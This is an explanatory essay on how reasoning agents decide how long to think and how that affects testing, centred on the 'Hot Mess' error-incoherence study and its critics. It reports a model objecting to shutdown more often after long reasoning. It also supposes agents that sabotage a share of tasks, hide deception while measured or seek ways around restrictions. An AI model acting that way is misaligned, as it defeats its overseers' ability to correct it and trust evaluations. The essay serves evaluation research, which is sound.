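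A controller could also remove misleading material from the model's view. In *State of Thought Enables Endogenous Reasoning*, Gong, Hou and colleagues (2026) trained one with only 582 parameters to choose which earlier steps a model still sees and when it stops. With it, Llama-3.1-8B scored within about a point of ordinary step-by-step prompting on two sets of mathematics problems and improved much more on some logic and reading tasks. But this controller selects among the model's own earlier steps and doesn't change the question, so the model would still see the percentages in the game-counting question at every step.

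## What do these failures imply for predicting agents that choose how long to think?

Predictions of an agent's behaviour will often be wrong if they assume it thinks for exactly as long as the benefit justifies the time and compute. Reasoning models think somewhat longer about harder questions, but they hardly respond to the stakes, and they often continue after settling on an answer. Their answers to the same question also vary more among longer runs than among shorter ones, so one run doesn't reliably predict the next. A tester therefore has to run each task many times, at several effort settings, and check how behaviour varies with the length the agent chose.

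### What an observer could predict about an ideal agent

If an agent decided how long to think based on the true value of more thought, an observer who knew its goals could predict a lot without reading its reasoning. The agent would think longer when more thought was likely to improve the answer and when more depended on getting it right. It would stop once further thought was unlikely to change its decision. Apart from the time and tokens used, thinking longer would not, on average, leave the agent worse off by its own standards.

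The evidence weakly supports the prediction about difficulty. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models four times on each of the 500 software bugs in SWE-bench Verified. Experts had estimated how long a professional would need to fix each bug. Agents used more tokens on bugs with longer estimates, but the rank correlation was only 0.32. About 7% of the bugs rated at under 15 minutes took more tokens than the average bug rated at over an hour. Human ratings may be a poor measure of difficulty for models, since a bug that takes a person an hour may be easy for a model that has seen many like it.

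The prediction about stakes mostly fails. In the exams that Fan, Cheng and colleagues gave to models, the number of tokens a model used on a question hardly depended on how many points the question was worth.

Models also keep working after the decision is settled, contrary to prediction, as QwQ did when it solved "2 plus 3" thirteen times. An ideal agent would also give up when further work had little chance of success. Bai and colleagues compared 230 bugs that all eight models fixed with 100 that none of them fixed. The models generally used more tokens on the bugs they couldn't fix. The difference was under half a million tokens for GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, but about two million for Moonshot's Kimi-K2. Some of this extra work may have been reasonable, because an agent can't know at the start that it won't be able to fix a bug. But the models ranked in much the same order by token use on both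 sets of bugs, so heavy use seems to depend more on the model than on the bug.

Whether longer thinking leaves the agent worse off depends on the task. The small models that Zhou and colleagues tested in mathematics rarely lost a correct answer by continuing to think, while Claude Opus 4 often did worse with longer thinking on questions with tempting distractors. It also depends on whose goals define "worse". When Claude Sonnet 4 objects to shutdown more often after long reasoning, its developer may consider that a worse result, but it isn't clearly worse by the model's own goals.

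Asking the agent in advance how much work it will do doesn't help much either. Bai and colleagues had models estimate their own token use before starting. The correlation between estimated and actual use was at most 0.39, and every model underestimated.

### Consistent and inconsistent errors

An observer can predict an agent's mistakes more precisely if it makes the same ones every time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a study from the same Anthropic fellowship programme as the work on inverse scaling, measured how consistent models' errors are. They ran each question many times and split the error into two parts:

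error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the right answer and the model's average answer over all the runs. Variance measures how far the individual runs scatter around that average. The researchers add up both quantities over a set of questions and define:

error-incoherence = total variance / total error

A value of 0 means the model makes the same mistakes in every run, and a value of 1 means its errors are entirely inconsistent. The table shows invented results for a question with four options, where A is correct. It uses one of the paper's measures of error, the squared distance between the model's answer and the right one.

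| Answers over many runs | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | 2.00 | 0.00 | 2.00 | 0% |
| A 40%, B 60% | 0.72 | 0.48 | 1.20 | 40% |
| A 40%, B, C and D 20% each | 0.48 | 0.72 | 1.20 | 60% |
| A 95%, B 5% | 0.005 | 0.095 | 0.10 | 95% |

The models in the second and third rows are right equally often, but the third model's mistakes are harder to predict. The model in the last row is almost always right but has the highest error-incoherence, because the measure describes the kind of error rather than the amount.

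Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family. The tasks were GPQA's science questions, the general-knowledge exam MMLU, the bugs in SWE-bench Verified, and the collection of safety questions that includes Survival Instinct. They ran each question at least 30 times. For GPQA and MMLU, they also changed the example questions in the prompt between some runs, so part of the inconsistency comes from the prompt rather than from chance.

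### Longer runs disagree more

On every kind of task, questions with longer average reasoning had higher error-incoherence. This could simply be because hard questions take longer and also lead to more scattered mistakes. To account for difficulty, the researchers split the runs on each GPQA question at the median length. The longer runs had much higher error-incoherence than the shorter ones, although their accuracy was about the same. The researchers found the same pattern on SWE-bench when they split the runs by the number of actions.

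Accuracy can stay the same while consistency falls. Suppose a model answers ten questions with two options each. In its short runs, it always gets the same five right and the other five wrong. In its long runs, it gets each question right half the time. Accuracy is 50% in both cases, but error-incoherence rises from 0 to 50%. Someone who has seen one short run can predict the next one perfectly, but seeing one long run doesn't help predict another.

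The comparison doesn't show that longer thinking makes a model less consistent, since wavering between two answers may itself make a model write more. Some questions may also allow only one plausible answer after a short argument but several after a long one. When the researchers raised the reasoning budget on GPQA, accuracy improved and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. They suggest that a larger budget lets the models backtrack and correct errors more. The effect of the budget was much smaller than the difference between naturally short and long runs, and mostly in the opposite direction. An unusually long run is therefore a warning sign, but lowering the budget wouldn't necessarily make the model more consistent.

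Safety questions illustrate this inconsistency. When asked about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 switched between the two possible answers in almost every run. The researchers picked this example because its variance was among the highest, so it isn't typical, but it shows how little we can learn from a single answer about shutdown. When they removed the answer options from the safety questions and measured how much the written answers differed in meaning, the differences also generally grew with reasoning length. Bias isn't clearly defined for these open questions because they have no single right answer to measure it from.

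Averaging several runs makes the result more consistent. Using 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question, the researchers found that variance was inversely proportional to the number of answers they averaged, while bias stayed the same. For example, if bias² is 0.1 and variance is 0.3, error-incoherence is 75%. Averaging three answers cuts variance to 0.1 and error-incoherence to 50%, and averaging thirty cuts variance to 0.01 and error-incoherence to 9%. An agent often can't use this remedy because some actions, such as deleting a customer's records, can't be undone.

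Larger models were not reliably more consistent. In the Qwen3 family, error-incoherence fell with size on easy questions and stayed level or rose on the hardest, although the upward trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curved surface. Increasing the size of these networks reduced bias faster than variance, so in effect they learned the right target before they learned to reach it reliably.

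### From scattered errors to forecasts about goals

Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. This forecast drew more criticism than the measurements behind it. In *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, posted on the forum LessWrong, RobertM objects that "incoherent" suggests an agent without stable goals, whereas the paper measures only how much of a model's error is variance rather than bias. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would be extremely "incoherent", but it could still have a harmful goal. RobertM also calls the results on model size mixed at best, but accepts that incoherence rises with task length.

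One of the paper's authors replied under the post that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name, and agreed that some of the writing overstated the implications. The current version of the paper uses "error-incoherence". Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author, apologized for the accompanying blog post, which the team revised, but defended the paper. According to Sohl-Dickstein, a model that secretly pursued a wrong goal would consistently reach an outcome nobody wanted, so its failures would appear as bias. If its wrong goals instead differed from run to run, those goals would be less dangerous because the runs would not all work toward the same outcome.

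That defence assumes the hidden goal affects most runs. Suppose an agent sabotages 5% of its tasks, always in the same way, and does the rest properly. Its results match the last row of the table, so its error-incoherence is 95%, although every failure serves the same goal. RobertM similarly argues that a deceptive model could look inconsistent but friendly for as long as anyone was measuring it. A commenter adds that the best strategy is sometimes random. An ideal rock-paper-scissors player, for instance, varies its moves unpredictably while pursuing a single goal.

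Another commenter partly defends the forecast. If advanced models acquired strong general abilities before they acquired the right goals, their failures should be competent and consistent. Scattered errors are therefore some evidence against that scenario, though the commenter calls this evidence extremely weak. It is also limited by the tasks, because multiple-choice questions and software tests have clear targets, and Hägele and colleagues believe training rewarded roughly the right thing on them. They warn that where training rewards the wrong thing, the resulting bias could dominate as models improve.

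Inconsistent errors can also have different causes. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, another LessWrong post, distinguishes an agent that loses track of an early instruction, one that never looks for a hazard it could have found, and one whose values are poorly calibrated. To test for the first, the post proposes repeating the important information just before the agent decides. If the agent then acts correctly, it had probably lost track of that information. The post predicts that this cause will account for most inconsistency in long runs, but it reports no experiment.

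For now, the study supports the prediction that a naturally long run is harder to anticipate from earlier runs than a short one. It provides little evidence about which goals a future agent will have.

### One effort setting produces many lengths

With adaptive thinking, the user chooses an effort setting, but the agent determines the length of each run as it works. Length is therefore an outcome, like accuracy, and the same cause can affect both, such as an early misunderstanding.

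Run lengths vary even when the task stays the same. In *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026), researchers gave an agent the same prompt and code ten times. The most expensive run typically used about 2.5 times as many input tokens as the cheapest, and the amount of reasoning varied even more. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) found that spending varied from run to run by a typical factor of 1.34 at a fixed effort setting. If a typical run cost $1.00, many would cost between about $0.75 and $1.34. The spread in dollars grew almost in proportion to the average cost, so settings that make an agent work more also make its costs less predictable.

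Another model's behaviour may help an observer predict which questions will produce long runs. Hägele and colleagues found that questions that took one model a long time tended to take others a long time too, even across models from different companies. GPQA's human difficulty ratings were a poor guide to run length.

A test at one effort setting therefore samples a mixture of lengths. Suppose an agent behaves badly in 1% of its short runs and 5% of its long ones. If 5% of runs in the test are long, the overall rate is:

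0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 5% = 1.2%

If 40% of runs are long once customers use the agent, the same calculation gives:

0.60 × 1% + 0.40 × 5% = 2.6%

The rate more than doubles even though the agent behaves no worse at either length. The mix of lengths could shift because customers give the agent harder tasks than the test contained, they choose a higher effort setting, or an update makes the agent think longer by default.

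### Why the rates may not carry over

The second calculation assumes that the additional long runs would behave like the ones in the test. But the agent, not the tester, decided which test runs became long, and it may have gone on longest where it was confused or the request was unusual. Runs that are long for some other reason could behave differently. In the example, 35% of runs are newly long, and the overall rate depends on how those runs behave:

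| Why more runs are long | Bad behaviour in the newly long runs | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|
| Customers raise the effort setting, and length itself does no harm | 1% | 1.2% |
| Customers raise the effort setting, and length itself causes the harm | 5% | 2.6% |
| Customers bring harder work, which causes more trouble than the test did | 10% | 4.35% |

The rate could even fall. In experiments by Fu and colleagues, higher effort helped models refuse requests whose harmful purpose was hard to spot. If some runs become long because the agent is checking what a request is for, they may be safer than the short runs they replace.

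The GPQA results are an example of this problem. A larger budget made errors more consistent for most of the models, but someone who saw only that longer runs had less consistent errors would have predicted the opposite.

### How to test such an agent

The first step in predicting an agent is to run it repeatedly, because a single run can misrepresent it. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) compared six pairings of a coding agent with a model, running each pairing 52 times on the same task. Among the runs that followed the task's rules, the average scores of the six pairings differed by at most 0.0095. Repeated runs of a typical pairing had a standard deviation of 0.0107, so comparing one run of each could easily rank the pairings wrongly.

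A tester needs about 300 runs for a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs in 1% of runs. Rare behaviour in long runs is even harder to find. If 5% of runs are long, 300 runs include only about 15 long ones, and there is a 46% chance that none of them shows a behaviour that occurs in 5% of long runs. For a 95% chance of seeing it, the tester needs 59 long runs, or about 1,200 runs in total.

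The tester should run the same tasks at every effort setting customers can choose and report the results for each. Because the tester assigns the settings, differences in the results show the effect of changing the setting, but not whether thinking length caused it. Anthropic says that at higher effort, Claude Fable 5.2 may start additional agents to review its own work, which Fable 5.1 did not do on the same tasks. Counting only the main agent's tokens would miss that work.

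Within each setting, the tester should also report results by the runs' actual length. Splitting the runs on each task at that task's median length, as Hägele and colleagues did, prevents hard tasks from filling the long group. A second breakdown by total length, across all tasks, lets customers compare the test's mix of run lengths with their own. If 5% of the test's runs used more than 50,000 tokens and 40% of a customer's do, the headline rate may not apply to that customer.

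A customer deciding whether to use high effort needs the comparison between effort settings. Someone monitoring an agent that has already used far more tokens than usual needs the comparison between run lengths, because it shows whether such runs deserve closer attention, whatever made them long.

When people can read only some of the records, the longest runs are also the best place to look for problems. With the rates above, 50 runs picked at random from 1,000 would contain 0.6 cases of bad behaviour on average, while the 50 longest would contain 2.5. The tester can't estimate the rate for the whole test from the longest runs alone, but can also read a random sample of the shorter runs and weight each group's rate by its share of all runs.

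Runs that hit a limit belong in a separate category. Hägele and colleagues stopped their SWE-bench agents after an hour or 250 messages and scored each stopped run as if the agent had changed nothing. That rule is reasonable for measuring success, but it gives many of the longest runs the same result regardless of what the agent did. A tester looking for bad behaviour should examine what the agent did before the limit.

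### What hidden reasoning prevents

Outsiders can do most of this for commercial models by using the reported token counts, but a count can't show why a run was long. An agent that uses 60,000 tokens may have been checking a risky step, repeating the same steps, or looking for a way around a restriction. Another model's summary of the reasoning may leave out the passage that would show which of these happened.

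Hidden reasoning also prevents experiments like those of Zhou and colleagues, who cut traces partway through to separate the effect of a trace's length from the reasons it was long. With Claude Fable 5.2, an outside tester can't keep the agent's earlier reasoning while changing the instructions that led to it. According to Anthropic, if a customer edits earlier messages and sends the reasoning back, the system rejects the request, or drops the reasoning if the customer has chosen that option.

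Records of real failures are hard to investigate for the same reason. Fable 5.2's reasoning can be used only in the account that produced it or in a linked one. If a customer gives an outside researcher the record of a long, failed run, the researcher can replay the visible messages, but without a linked account the model will continue without its original reasoning. If the model then behaves properly, the researcher won't know whether the original reasoning caused the failure or the failure was rare.
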